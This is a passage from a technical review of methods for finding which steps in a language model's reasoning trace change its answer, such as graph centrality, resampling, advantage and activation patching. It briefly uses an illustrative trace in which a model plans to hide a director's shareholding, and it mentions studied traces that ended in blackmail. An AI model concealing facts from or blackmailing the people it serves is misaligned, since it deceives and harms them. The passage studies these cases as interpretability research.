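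Misra and colleagues tested six judge models on 300 machine-written debates containing 7,000 arguments. When the judges ranked the arguments directly, the average Kendall's τ between two judges was 0.337 for arguments written independently and 0.309 for ten-turn debates. With GRASP, the averages rose to 0.623 and 0.626. They say agreement more than doubled in both settings, though the first increase is a factor of 1.85. GRASP ranked one argument for requiring search warrants first or second with all six judges, while five direct rankings placed it between 5th and 20th.

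The improvement was smaller at the top of the list, which matters to someone who will read only a few passages. The average overlap between two judges' top three arguments rose from 0.385 to 0.509 for independent arguments and from 0.410 to 0.487 for debates.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that the ranking is right. GRASP scores did not correlate with human ratings of how convincing the arguments were, and Misra and colleagues say they aren't meant to. The scores measure how well an argument withstands the attacks in the graph, so an argument that nobody attacks scores well by default. In their four-argument example, a side argument with no attackers ranks first with a score of 1.000, ahead of the central claim at 0.839. In the supplier trace, the formula might rank sentence 1 first because nothing in the trace disputes that the company needs a supplier.

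GRASP also needs a judgment for every ordered pair of arguments. A trace of 144 sentences has 20,592 such pairs.

### How well labelled graphs agree

Dependency graphs are only useful if the labels don't vary much with the model that assigns them. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, October 2026) gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra the same 6,550 questions about long documents, along with the correct answers and supporting evidence. Each model had to write the shortest derivation from the evidence to the answer as a graph, following detailed rules about what counted as one step.

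| Property of the graph | Models gave the same value | Values differed by two or more | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (steps on the longest path to the answer) | 65.6% | 2.8% | 0.48 |
| Width (most steps at any one level) | 59.6% | 9.4% | 0.42 |
| Total number of steps | 46.7% | 16.3% | 0.56 |

This is moderate agreement on a fairly easy test. About 35% of the questions needed only one level of reasoning, which leaves little room for disagreement about depth. The three properties are also totals for the whole graph, so two graphs could match on all three but differ in which steps they connect, and a centrality ranking depends on those connections.

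Two auditors then compared the graphs for 40 questions without knowing which model had drawn them. For the 20 questions on which the models agreed about depth, both auditors found both graphs acceptable. On the other 20, one auditor accepted both graphs 18 times and preferred Gemini's twice. The other preferred Gemini's 14 times and GPT's three times. Neither judged both graphs inadequate on any question. One argument can apparently have several acceptable graphs, so a step's rank may depend on which graph the analyst gets.

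The models in this study also reconstructed a tidy derivation from a known answer. Real traces contain false starts and changes of plan, so they are probably harder to label. Feng and colleagues report that all of Claude's diagrams compiled without error, but this shows only that the code was valid. They compared a separate set of labels, which marked passages as progress or review, with human judgments and found about 90% agreement, but they report no such check of the graphs.

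### Failed branches

Feng and colleagues used their graphs to study whole traces instead of ranking steps. Claude also marked each step as successful or as part of a failed attempt that the model had abandoned, which gives the failed-step fraction:

$$FSF=\frac{\text{failed steps}}{\text{all steps}}$$

They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 science questions. Among traces for the same question, a lower failed-step fraction went with higher accuracy for every model on both sets. The fraction predicted accuracy more consistently than trace length or the share of the trace spent on review. The other graph measures they tried, including the average number of later steps reachable from each step, were weaker predictors and mostly significant only in mathematics.

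Feng and colleagues then sampled 64 traces per problem and chose the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, this improved accuracy by roughly 5–13% over choosing at random. The result shows that the fraction predicts success. Feng and colleagues also call it causal evidence, but choosing among finished traces doesn't change any of them, so it doesn't show that failed steps cause errors.

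Their editing experiment is a better test of causation. They took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, and cut each off just after a failed branch. They then had the model continue each trace eight times with the branch intact, eight times with it removed, and eight times with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

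| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from how the traces were chosen. They all ended in wrong answers, and the chance of success tends to fall toward the end of such a trace, so going back to an earlier point would help somewhat whatever the deleted text contained. Deleting successful stretches of similar length would show how much of the gain is due to the failed branches, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison.

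If even part of the effect is real, it is a serious problem for centrality. Feng and colleagues told Claude to draw the graph so that each new attempt connects to the step where it branched off, not to the dead end before it. A dead end therefore has no path to the answer, and a ranking that works back from the answer puts it at the bottom. But the failed attempt is still in the model's context when the model writes the next one, and can change what the model writes.

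When Liu and colleagues deleted every step with no path to the answer and had the model answer again, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. But they deleted these steps from finished traces, which still contained the steps leading to the answer, so the model had little left to decide. Feng and colleagues instead had the model redo the rest of the reasoning. Dead ends may matter mainly because they influence the steps that follow, and Liu and colleagues' test left those later steps in place.

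### Centrality and causes

A labelled dependency records how the text reads, which may differ from what the model used. Liu and colleagues measured the difference by checking how well the model could predict each step from different parts of the earlier text. If $q$ is the question, $A_i$ the step, $A_{<i}$ all earlier steps and $\sigma_i$ the labelled premises, then

$$I(A_i;A_{<i}\mid q)=I(A_i;\sigma_i\mid q)+I(A_i;A_{<i}\setminus\sigma_i\mid q,\sigma_i)$$

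The left side is the information that all the earlier steps give about step $i$, beyond what the question gives. The first term on the right is the part that comes from the labelled premises, and the second is what the other earlier steps add. For a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the other steps accounted for 17.7% of the total on one set of mathematics problems, 19.7% on a harder set, and 26.0% on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

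The labels therefore capture most, but not all, of what helps to predict the next step. The calculation also favours them, because it credits the premise with any information that another step shares. Predicting a step is also different from determining the answer. Du and colleagues conclude that a step's effect on the answer can't be fully read from the text, and this limit also applies to a graph labelled from the text.

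Such a graph can miss important sentences, as the supplier trace shows. No later sentence uses information from sentence 2, the plan to read the delivery records first. The same is true of sentence 7, the plan to hide the director's shareholding, and the model never mentions that plan again. A labeller would probably leave both sentences without edges, so PageRank would give them the minimum score whichever way the arrows ran, even though sentence 2 is load-bearing and sentence 7 is the safety-relevant passage. A later section covers comparisons with safety labels, which test how often this happens.

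Published tests that compare the centrality of individual steps with causal measures are hard to find. Revalor and colleagues come closest, but they ranked whole chains of reasoning. They sampled 20 short chains per question, turned each into a dependency graph, and picked the one most similar to the rest in structure and content, which they call a "load-bearing path". They then showed the model that chain and forbade it to reuse any of its steps or conclusions. They report that the model's reasoning became less faithful and that accuracy fell in some targeted cases. But forbidding a correct conclusion could lower accuracy even if the chain weren't central. The test also can't show which step within a chain mattered.

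A direct test could use the sentence-to-sentence measure that Bogdan and colleagues developed. They keep or replace sentence $i$, let the model continue many times, and count how often a later sentence $j$ still appears in some form:

$$\text{importance}(i\to j)=P(j\text{ appears}\mid i\text{ kept})-P(j\text{ appears}\mid i\text{ replaced})$$

A sentence counts as appearing if some sentence in the continuation has a similarity in meaning to it above 0.8. The results form a graph with causal edges. Blocking the model's attention to a sentence is another way to build such a graph. An analyst could compare these edges with the labelled ones and check whether the most central steps also change the answer most. The test would need a simple baseline, such as a step's position in the trace, because a centrality score might do well only by favouring early steps.

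Building the causal graph requires rerunning the model, so graph ranking loses its main advantage. The same reruns directly show how often the final answer changes when a sentence is replaced, so an analyst who has them doesn't need centrality to estimate that effect.

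## Measuring a step's effect by resampling the rest of the trace

A finished trace is only one of many that the model could have written from the same prompt. To find out whether a step changed the answer, an analyst can take the model back to that point, let it continue many times, and compare the final answers with and without the step. For sentence $i$ of a trace, the procedure is:

1. Choose the outcome to record, such as the final answer.
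2. Cut the trace just before sentence $i$ and sample, say, 100 rollouts. Each time, the model writes its own sentence $i$ and continues to a final answer.
3. Cut the trace just after the original sentence $i$ and sample another 100 rollouts.
4. Compare the two sets of outcomes.

The rollouts from just after one sentence are also the rollouts from just before the next, so each sentence needs only one new set.

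Resampling is informative only when the answer varies from run to run. If a model gives the same answer in every run, its steps can have almost no measurable effect on that answer. Bogdan and colleagues ran their model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and chose ten that it solved 25–75% of the time. Running the prompt from the start a few dozen times before resampling a trace is a useful way to check that the answer varies.

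### Three measures of importance

For each of the ten problems, Bogdan and colleagues took one DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer, 20 in total. They sampled 100 rollouts at each sentence and left out the last part of each trace, where more than 98% of rollouts already agreed on the answer.

They compared the answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

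$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of rollouts that give answer $a$ without the sentence, and $Q(a)$ is the share with it. The result is in nats, and is 0 when the two distributions are the same. Three measures of importance apply this formula to different samples.

| Measure | What the model does after the cut | What the analyst compares |
|---|---|---|
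| Forced-answer importance | Answers at once | Answers just before and just after the sentence |
| Resampling importance | Finishes reasoning, then answers | All rollouts from before the sentence, and all from after it |
| Counterfactual importance | Finishes reasoning, then answers | Only those rollouts from before the sentence in which the model wrote something different in its place, and all from after it |

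Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer by interrupting its trace and adding the opening words of a final answer, so it only had to fill in the answer itself.

Measuring counterfactual importance requires a rule for when two sentences differ in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues used a small language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They counted a new sentence as different if its cosine similarity to the original was below 0.8.

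This filter can change a score a great deal, as the supplier trace shows. In the invented figures given earlier, 90% of runs ended with Corvane when the model planned to read the delivery records first, and 35% did when it planned to begin with prices. Suppose that the model, when it reaches that point, chooses deliveries 80% of the time and prices 20% of the time. From just before sentence 2, the share of rollouts that end with Corvane is then

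$$0.8\times 0.90+0.2\times 0.35=0.79$$

Resampling importance, which compares 79% with 90%, is about 0.05 nats. Counterfactual importance, which compares 35% with 90%, is about 0.89 nats. Resampling importance is low because most of the "without" rollouts contain the same plan.

Resampling importance tends to underestimate the effect of sentences that the model often writes again, provided that the repeated sentences lead to the same answers as the original, because including these repeats in the comparison can only bring the two distributions closer together. The example also shows an underestimate, although Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the measure may overestimate the effect of such sentences.

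The filter's threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity between original and resampled sentences, so about half of all resampled sentences count as different, whether or not their meaning differs. Such similarity scores also tend to depend more on wording than on numbers. If the model replaces "6×65536=393216" with the same line but a wrong product, the two sentences look almost identical, so the filter would probably discard a replacement that could change the answer. This would lower the measured effect of calculations in particular.

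### Calculations, plans and second thoughts

Bogdan and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight types. Most of the examples below come from the trace that the next part covers in detail.

| Type | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the problem | "I need to find the area of a circle with radius 5 cm." |
| Plan generation | Decides what to do next | "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." |
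| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail | "Each digit represents a power of 16." |
| Active computation | Calculates | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt or backtracks | "Wait, is that always the case?" |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises results | "That's five digits in total." |
| Self-checking | Verifies earlier work | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
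| Final answer emission | States the answer | "Therefore, the answer is…" |

Of the sentences, 32.7% were active computation, 20.1% were fact recall, 15.5% were plans, and 14.0% were expressions of doubt or backtracking.

Plans and expressions of doubt scored highest on counterfactual importance, while active computation scored highest on forced-answer importance. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern for counterfactual importance on the same problems.

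The difference comes from what each method lets the model do after the cut. A model that has to answer immediately can use only what it has already worked out. A plan contains no result, so adding it barely changes the forced answer, which changes when the calculation supplies a number. When the model is free to continue, a good plan usually leads to the calculation, so the plan raises the chance of a right answer as soon as it is written. The calculation itself then adds little, because most rollouts would have included it anyway.

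Resampling is therefore usually a better guide to load-bearing steps than forced answers, because it shows when the outcome became likely. Forced answers show when the text so far is enough for the model to answer. But the ranking of sentence types comes from only ten mathematics problems and two fairly small models. It may also partly reflect position, because less of the outcome is settled early in the trace. Statements of the final answer, which come near the end, had the lowest counterfactual importance.

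### From 20 bits to 19

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. The obvious answer is 5 × 4 = 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

With sentences numbered from zero, the model reaches an answer of 20 bits in sentence 8 and repeats it in sentence 11. Sentence 12 is a plan to check this answer by either converting the number or looking for a leading zero. Sentence 13 is a different plan, to calculate the number's decimal value and then find how many bits that value needs.

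The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. A reader looking for the turning point might well have picked sentence 12, because it mentions the leading zero that caused the mistake.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 in other rollouts. Two led to the right answer. One of these proposed converting to decimal first, much as the original did, and the other proposed converting the number step by step. The other three led to wrong answers, even though one of them began by writing the first digit as 0110, which includes the crucial leading zero.

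In the original trace, the model calculates that the number is 419,430 in decimal. It is between $2^{18}$ (262,144) and $2^{19}$ (524,288), so it needs 19 bits, as the model concludes in sentence 41. The model then notices the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the conversion, and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros explain the difference.

Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 doesn't show the sentence's importance, because at that point the model has a new plan but no decimal value, and the only answer it has worked out is still 20.

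In a post about the study, Bogdan and Macar go further and claim that sentence 13 determines the contents of all the sentences after it. The transcript doesn't support this. In sentences 68 to 73, the model has still not settled on 19 or 20 bits, and the rollouts did not all end correctly until after that point. Sentence 13 made the right answer much more likely but didn't guarantee it.

The same rollouts supply the sentence-to-sentence measure described earlier. In another problem, the model had to count how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It got 89 and then wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of each of five later checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32. An earlier sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the probability of one of those checks by 0.22. The trace still ended in a wrong answer, so a sentence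 can cause a lot of checking without correcting anything.

### Advantage

Du and colleagues measure importance using a quantity from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The value $V(s)$ is the probability that the model will reach a chosen outcome from the partial trace $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability once step $a$ has been added. The advantage of the step is the difference:

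$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The analyst estimates both probabilities from rollouts. Du and colleagues mostly use the model's own answer as the outcome. They call this version self-advantage, and it also applies when that answer is wrong.

Suppose that 60% of rollouts give answer X and 40% give answer Y before a step, and that the split is 10% to 90% after it. The divergence is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9}\approx 1.075-0.324\approx 0.75\text{ nats}$$

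The advantage is $0.9-0.4=+0.5$ for Y and $0.1-0.6=-0.5$ for X. Swapping the two distributions in the formula would give a divergence of 0.55, so a reported divergence also depends on their order.

Du and colleagues object that the divergence doesn't show whether a step helps or harms. If Y is correct, the step above helps a great deal. A step that moved the split from 40% X and 60% Y to 90% X and 10% Y would do as much harm, but its divergence would also be 0.75. They also point out that changes among irrelevant answers can inflate the score. For example, if the correct answer stays at 10% while two wrong answers swap their shares of 60% and 30%, the divergence is 0.21 nats, although the advantage for the correct answer is zero.

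If an answer appears in 5% of rollouts before a step and in none after it, the formula divides by zero, so the analyst has to replace the zero with a small number. For the same rollouts, choosing 0.005 adds about 0.12 to the score and choosing 0.0001 adds about 0.31.

The divergence is still useful when the analyst has no single outcome in mind. If a step changes one wrong answer into another, an advantage calculated only for the correct answer would not show the change. An analyst can avoid most of these problems by calculating a separate advantage for each common answer.

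Advantage is closer to resampling importance than to counterfactual importance, because it compares the step with whatever the model would usually have written, including the same step. Du and colleagues derive the relation between advantage and a "leave-one-out" version, which compares the step only with different steps. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes step $a$ at that point, then

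$$A_{\text{LOO}}(s,a)=\frac{A(s,a)}{1-\pi(a\mid s)}$$

In the supplier example, sentence 2 has an advantage for Corvane of $0.90-0.79=0.11$. The model writes that plan 80% of the time, so the leave-one-out advantage is $0.11/0.2=0.55$, the gap between 90% and 35%. Du and colleagues didn't test the leave-one-out version because it requires a rule for when two steps are the same. They prefer plain advantage partly because counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing, since there are then few different sentences to compare.

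### Needed steps with no advantage

Du and colleagues describe a model evaluating a Boolean expression, a formula built from true and false statements. Suppose the expression is "(P or Q) and R", where P is false and Q and R are true. The model first writes that "P or Q" is true, then that the whole expression is true. The first step is logically necessary, and a model that wrote "false" there might well have answered wrongly. But a strong model gets this step right every time. The chance of a correct answer is 100% both before and after the step, so the step's advantage is zero.

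Du and colleagues consider the zero correct, because the step made the outcome no more likely than it already was. But for a checker, the step is load-bearing in the sense used here, because altering it could change the answer. Counterfactual importance can't show this either, since the model never writes a different step to compare. An analyst would have to write the wrong value into the trace and see what follows.

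A step with zero advantage may therefore have contributed nothing, or it may have contributed something the model would have written anyway. Calling every such step decorative would be a mistake, especially on tasks that are easy for the model.

Du and colleagues' conclusion about extended reasoning has a related problem. When they turned on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the share of responses in which a correct answer was more likely than not at every step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that thinking helps mainly by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But value measures how often the model succeeds when it is free to reason. A model that always multiplies two long numbers correctly on paper has a value of 1 before it writes a single digit, though it might fail if it had to answer at once. A high value at the start therefore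 shows that the model's reasoning is reliable, but the model may still need that reasoning to reach the answer.

### Finding the steps that changed the outcome

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if its advantage is larger than 0.1 in either direction. They split responses at blank lines, so a step is usually a paragraph, and they sample 50 rollouts at each step. Random variation between two sets of 50 can easily exceed 0.1, so comparing neighbouring steps one pair at a time would flag many steps that had no effect.

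Their changepoint test pools the rollouts from many steps. It assumes that the value stays level for a stretch and then jumps, and it works in four stages:

1. Estimate the value at every step from its 50 rollouts, which gives a line that runs along the trace.
2. Divide the line into level stretches. An algorithm adds a boundary only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty, which Du and colleagues chose so that at most 2% of simulated traces with no real change would get a boundary.
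3. Pool all the rollouts on each side of a boundary, and keep the boundary only if the probability that the jump exceeds 0.1 is at least 95%.
4. Discard the boundary unless the data place the jump at one particular step.

Pooling can detect changes that 50 rollouts can't, because a level stretch of 25 steps supplies 1,250 rollouts. With the model's own final answer as the outcome, the algorithm proposed 17,310 boundaries across the four model settings. Of these, 10,061 passed the size test and 7,563 also passed the location test. The median jump among those was about 0.31.

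To check the results, Du and colleagues split the 50 rollouts at each step into two halves, used one half to find consequential steps, and tested those steps on the other. Between 97% and 99% were consequential in the second half too. When they instead compared neighbouring steps one pair at a time, only 10–36% were.

Consequential steps were rare. With thinking off, they made up 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps on held-out problems from five mathematics benchmarks and 2.3% on a sixth. With thinking on, the share fell to about 0.5%, mostly because the traces were much longer. The number per response fell less, from about 1.3 to about 0.8, though the 0.8 figure covers only three of the benchmarks. Responses to harder problems had more of them. On AIME, a demanding school competition, almost every response had at least one.

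This is partly because the value after one step is the value before the next, so the advantages along a trace add up to the total change in value. If the model starts with a 95% chance of reaching its answer, its steps together can add at most 5 percentage points.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Types most often consequential in correct responses | Type most often consequential in incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
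| Thinking off | Uncertainty management, self-checking | Final answer emission |
| Thinking on | Active computation, uncertainty management | Final answer emission |

Uncertainty management ranks high here, as it did for Bogdan and colleagues, but planning doesn't lead in any of the four groups, and computation scores well in thinking traces. The two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different models, problems and measures. Bogdan and colleagues averaged the size of the effect over sentences after filtering for meaning, while this study counted paragraphs whose effect passed a threshold. As the supplier example shows, a plan that the model usually makes anyway would score much higher on the first measure than on the second. The evidence that doubt and backtracking often matter is stronger than the evidence for any full ranking of the types.

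Final answers appear often in incorrect responses, which suggests that the model sometimes makes up a wrong answer at the end. In those cases, a reader wouldn't find the decisive mistake in the earlier reasoning.

The 2% figure may leave out steps that had an effect. In simulations, the test found only about half of the jumps of 0.15 and about three-quarters of those of 0.2, and it never labels a change that reverses at the next step. It also handles gradual change badly. When the value climbed evenly over five steps, the test labelled a single step as consequential in 81% of simulated traces. Du and colleagues found signs of such climbs in up to 13% of thinking traces.

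Some answers also have no single decisive step. When the thinking model ended with a wrong answer, its confidence in that answer rose gradually in 59% of responses, meaning that no one step accounted for half of the rise. It rose suddenly in 24%. For the gradual cases, a list of the top few steps would mislead readers about how the model went wrong.

### When the model restates a deleted idea

A model may reintroduce an idea after the sentence that stated it is removed. If an analyst deletes sentence 5 of the supplier trace, for instance, the model may look up Corvane's capacity again. Counterfactual importance then compares traces that mention the capacity at sentence 5 with traces that mention it later, so it can be close to zero even if the recommendation depends on the figure.

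In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this by deleting the idea each time it returns. They resample from the chosen sentence and find the sentence in the new continuation that is closest in meaning to the original. If it is close enough, they cut the trace there and resample again. They stop when no close match appears or when they reach a set limit. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives.

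Suppose the capacity figure returns after the first cut and after the second, but not after the third. The procedure Macar and colleagues write out gives a resilience of 2, because the figure came back twice. Their verbal definition, the number of interventions needed before the content stays away, would give 3. The difference doesn't affect a ranking, but it matters when comparing scores between studies.

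They then define counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts in which the idea is absent from the chosen sentence onwards:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\text{ for all }j\ge i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$T_j$ is the new sentence at position $j$, and $\not\approx$ means two sentences differ in meaning. $A'$ is the outcome in the rollouts without the idea, and $A$ is the outcome with the original sentence in place. Ordinary counterfactual importance applies the condition only at $j=i$.

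The two measures can give quite different results. In traces that ended in blackmail (covered in a later section), ordinary counterfactual importance was fairly even across sentence types, but on the stricter version, planning sentences scored differently from the rest.

The stricter version is also harder to interpret when a model restates an idea in nearly every continuation, because few rollouts remain without it, and those few may be unusual in other ways. For example, the model may have already settled on Arden in the rollouts that never mention Corvane's capacity. The score would then attribute to the capacity figure a difference that something else caused. The measure also covers only what the model writes, and the model could still take the capacity into account from the company's files without mentioning it.

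### Sampling error

Rollouts give only an estimate of each probability. If the true probability is $p$ and the analyst samples $n$ rollouts on each side of a step, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is largest at $p=0.5$, where it is 0.10 for 50 rollouts and 0.07 for 100. The table shows the worst case for a trace of average length in Bogdan and colleagues' study, with 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

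| Rollouts per sentence | 95% margin of error | Smallest change with an 80% chance of detection | Rollouts for the whole trace | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.20 | 0.28 | 7,200 | 15 million |
| 100 | ±0.14 | 0.20 | 14,400 | 30 million |
| 392 | ±0.07 | 0.10 | 56,448 | 119 million |

Du and colleagues report that 50 rollouts can detect a change of 0.28, and that detecting a change of 0.1 takes 392 rollouts. Doubling the rollouts reduces the error by only about 30%. The error is smaller when the answer is nearly certain, so at $p=0.1$, 50 rollouts can detect a change of about 0.17.

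The semantic filter increases the error because it discards rollouts. If only 10 of the 100 rollouts started just before a sentence replace it with one that is different in meaning, the margin of error grows from ±0.14 to about ±0.33. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten rollouts remain. An analyst who reports counterfactual importance should therefore also report how many rollouts passed the filter.

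Testing many sentences adds false alarms. If none of the 144 sentences had any effect, a test with a 5% error rate would flag about seven of them. The top-ranked sentences are also likely to include some that scored high partly by luck. When Du and colleagues used fresh rollouts to recheck steps flagged by separate comparisons, the effects shrank to between 15% and 59% of the first estimates. Effects found with the changepoint test kept at least 93% of their original size. It is safer to resample a surprising turning point before building an explanation on it.

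Divergence also can't be negative, so random variation pushes it upwards. With two equally likely answers and 100 rollouts on each side, a sentence with no effect scores about 0.01 nats on average. With five possible answers, it scores about 0.04. Small divergences mean little unless the analyst compares them with this no-effect baseline.

### Cost

The token figures in the table assume that each rollout is about as long as the part of the trace it replaces. A rollout from the first sentence then rewrites the whole trace, and one from the last sentence writes almost nothing, so the average is half of 4,208, or 2,104 tokens. At 100 rollouts per sentence, this gives

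$$144\times 100\times 2{,}104\approx 30\text{ million tokens}$$

That is 7,200 times the length of the original trace. Forcing answers takes as many samples but only a few tokens each. At ten tokens per answer, the total would be about 144,000 tokens.

Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the compute it requires, and they consider it better suited to analyzing a trace afterward than to monitoring a model as it works. They suggest choosing carefully which positions to resample. An analyst could start with every tenth sentence, which takes about 1,500 rollouts and 3 million tokens here, and then resample the sentences in between where the value changes. This would miss a rise and a fall that cancel out within the same ten sentences.

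Another way to save compute is to spread the rollouts over many traces. Macar and colleagues did this for a model deciding whether to interview job applicants. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces and sampled one rollout from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the "yes" rate after the sentences in each group. A single rollout gives almost no information about one sentence's effect, but the average over hundreds of similar sentences can be precise.

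The averages also distinguish sentences that cause an outcome from those that only predict it. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision. Remarks that the applicant was overqualified did make a rejection more likely. This design suits a company that wants to know how a model makes the same kind of decision across many cases. To find which sentence decided one applicant's case, the analyst still has to resample that applicant's trace.

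## Testing a step by altering it, patching it or stopping early

Resampling can't test a step that the model writes the same way every time, such as "P or Q" in the Boolean example above. An analyst can instead write a mistake into the trace, keep the earlier text as it was, and see whether the answer changes. Patching keeps the text and replaces the activations behind it. Early stopping uses the forced answers described earlier.

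Most of these tests use far less compute than resampling. They also tend to show that much of a trace is decorative: it looks like reasoning but has almost no measured effect on the answer.

### Altering the numbers

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, randomly raise or lower each number in a sentence by 1, 2 or 3. If the sentence has no numbers, they delete it. They then stop the model right after that point with the words "The final result is" and measure the probability of $y^*$, the model's answer after its full trace.

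They do this twice, because a step can matter in two ways. The answer may depend on the step even when everything before it is correct. Or the step may be unnecessary while the earlier text is correct, but enough to rescue the answer when the earlier text is wrong. Let $P(c,x)$ be the probability of $y^*$, where $c$ is 1 if the earlier numbers are intact and 0 if they are altered, and $x$ says the same about the step. Then

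$$\text{necessity}=P(1,1)-P(1,0),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=P(0,1)-P(0,0)$$

$$TTS=\tfrac12\big(|\text{necessity}|+|\text{sufficiency}|\big)$$

The True Thinking Score (TTS) uses absolute values, so a step that pushes the model toward a wrong answer can score as high as one that helps. TTS needs four forced answers per sentence, or 576 for a trace of 144 sentences. Running 100 rollouts per sentence would take 14,400 rollouts for the same trace.

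Sentence 8 of the supplier trace repeats the late deliveries as 9, 7 and 1. The altered version might give them as 11, 6 and 4. When the earlier numbers change too, sentence 3 might give Brill and Corvane 4 late orders each. The table gives invented probabilities that the model answers "Corvane".

| | Sentence 8 intact | Sentence 8 altered |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier numbers intact | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Earlier numbers altered | 0.70 | 0.45 |

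Necessity is $0.92-0.91=0.01$, sufficiency is $0.70-0.45=0.25$, and the score is $(0.01+0.25)/2=0.13$. Altering the check in sentence 8 has little effect when sentence 3 gives the right figures, but the correct check restores much of Corvane's lead when sentence 3 is wrong. Testing necessity alone would have missed most of this effect.

Such small alterations work better for mathematics, where one wrong digit usually spoils the result, than for decisions. Altering sentence 5 this way might change the contract to 4,002 crates a month and the capacity of Corvane's plant to 4,999. Corvane would still qualify, so the sentence would score close to zero, even though a capacity of 3,000 should rule Corvane out. For questions without numbers, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 distort the meaning instead, for example by changing "bookstores" to "train stations" in a sentence about where magazines are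 sold. An analyst could likewise change the capacity figure enough to affect whether Corvane qualifies.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. These are the shares for three models on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Decorative steps |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | nearly 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 (about 1 trillion parameters) | about 35% |
| Nemotron3-Super-120B | nearly 30% |

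Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. In one case, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. Altering the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than one part in 100 billion, whether or not the earlier numbers were altered too.

Some low scores may reflect a step's position more than its content. Early in a hard problem, a model that has to answer at once will probably be wrong with or without the step, so the probability of $y^*$ is already low and can't fall much. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average. Like any forced-answer measure, this one also puts plans such as sentence 2 of the supplier trace at a disadvantage.

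To test the score, they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The score therefore identifies steps that a finished trace can do without. But, as in Liu and colleagues' deletion test, the deleted steps could already have influenced the ones that remained.

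Zhao and colleagues also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces shortened in this way. They claim that this cut the length of its reasoning on MATH by 66%, but their results show a cut of one third, from 732 to 488 tokens, so 66% is roughly the share that remained. Accuracy stayed at 88%. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, length fell by a fifth and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

### Patching the activations behind a step

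Editing a step shows how the model responds to different text, while activation patching tests whether the answer depends on what the model computed at a particular place. The analyst runs the model on two slightly different prompts, saves the activations from one run, and copies them into the same place in the other run.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used puzzles in which the model has to follow a chain of two to six facts about made-up names. A simplified example, also invented, shows how the test works:

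1. The prompt says that Blin's teacher is Dorv, Dorv's neighbour is Sath and Mulk's neighbour is Renn. It asks for the neighbour of Blin's teacher. The model writes "Dorv" as its first step and answers "Sath".
2. A second prompt changes one fact, so that Blin's teacher is Mulk. The model writes "Mulk" and answers "Renn". The analyst saves the activations at the word "Mulk".
3. The analyst reruns the first prompt, replaces the activations at "Dorv" with the saved ones in one layer, and lets the model continue.

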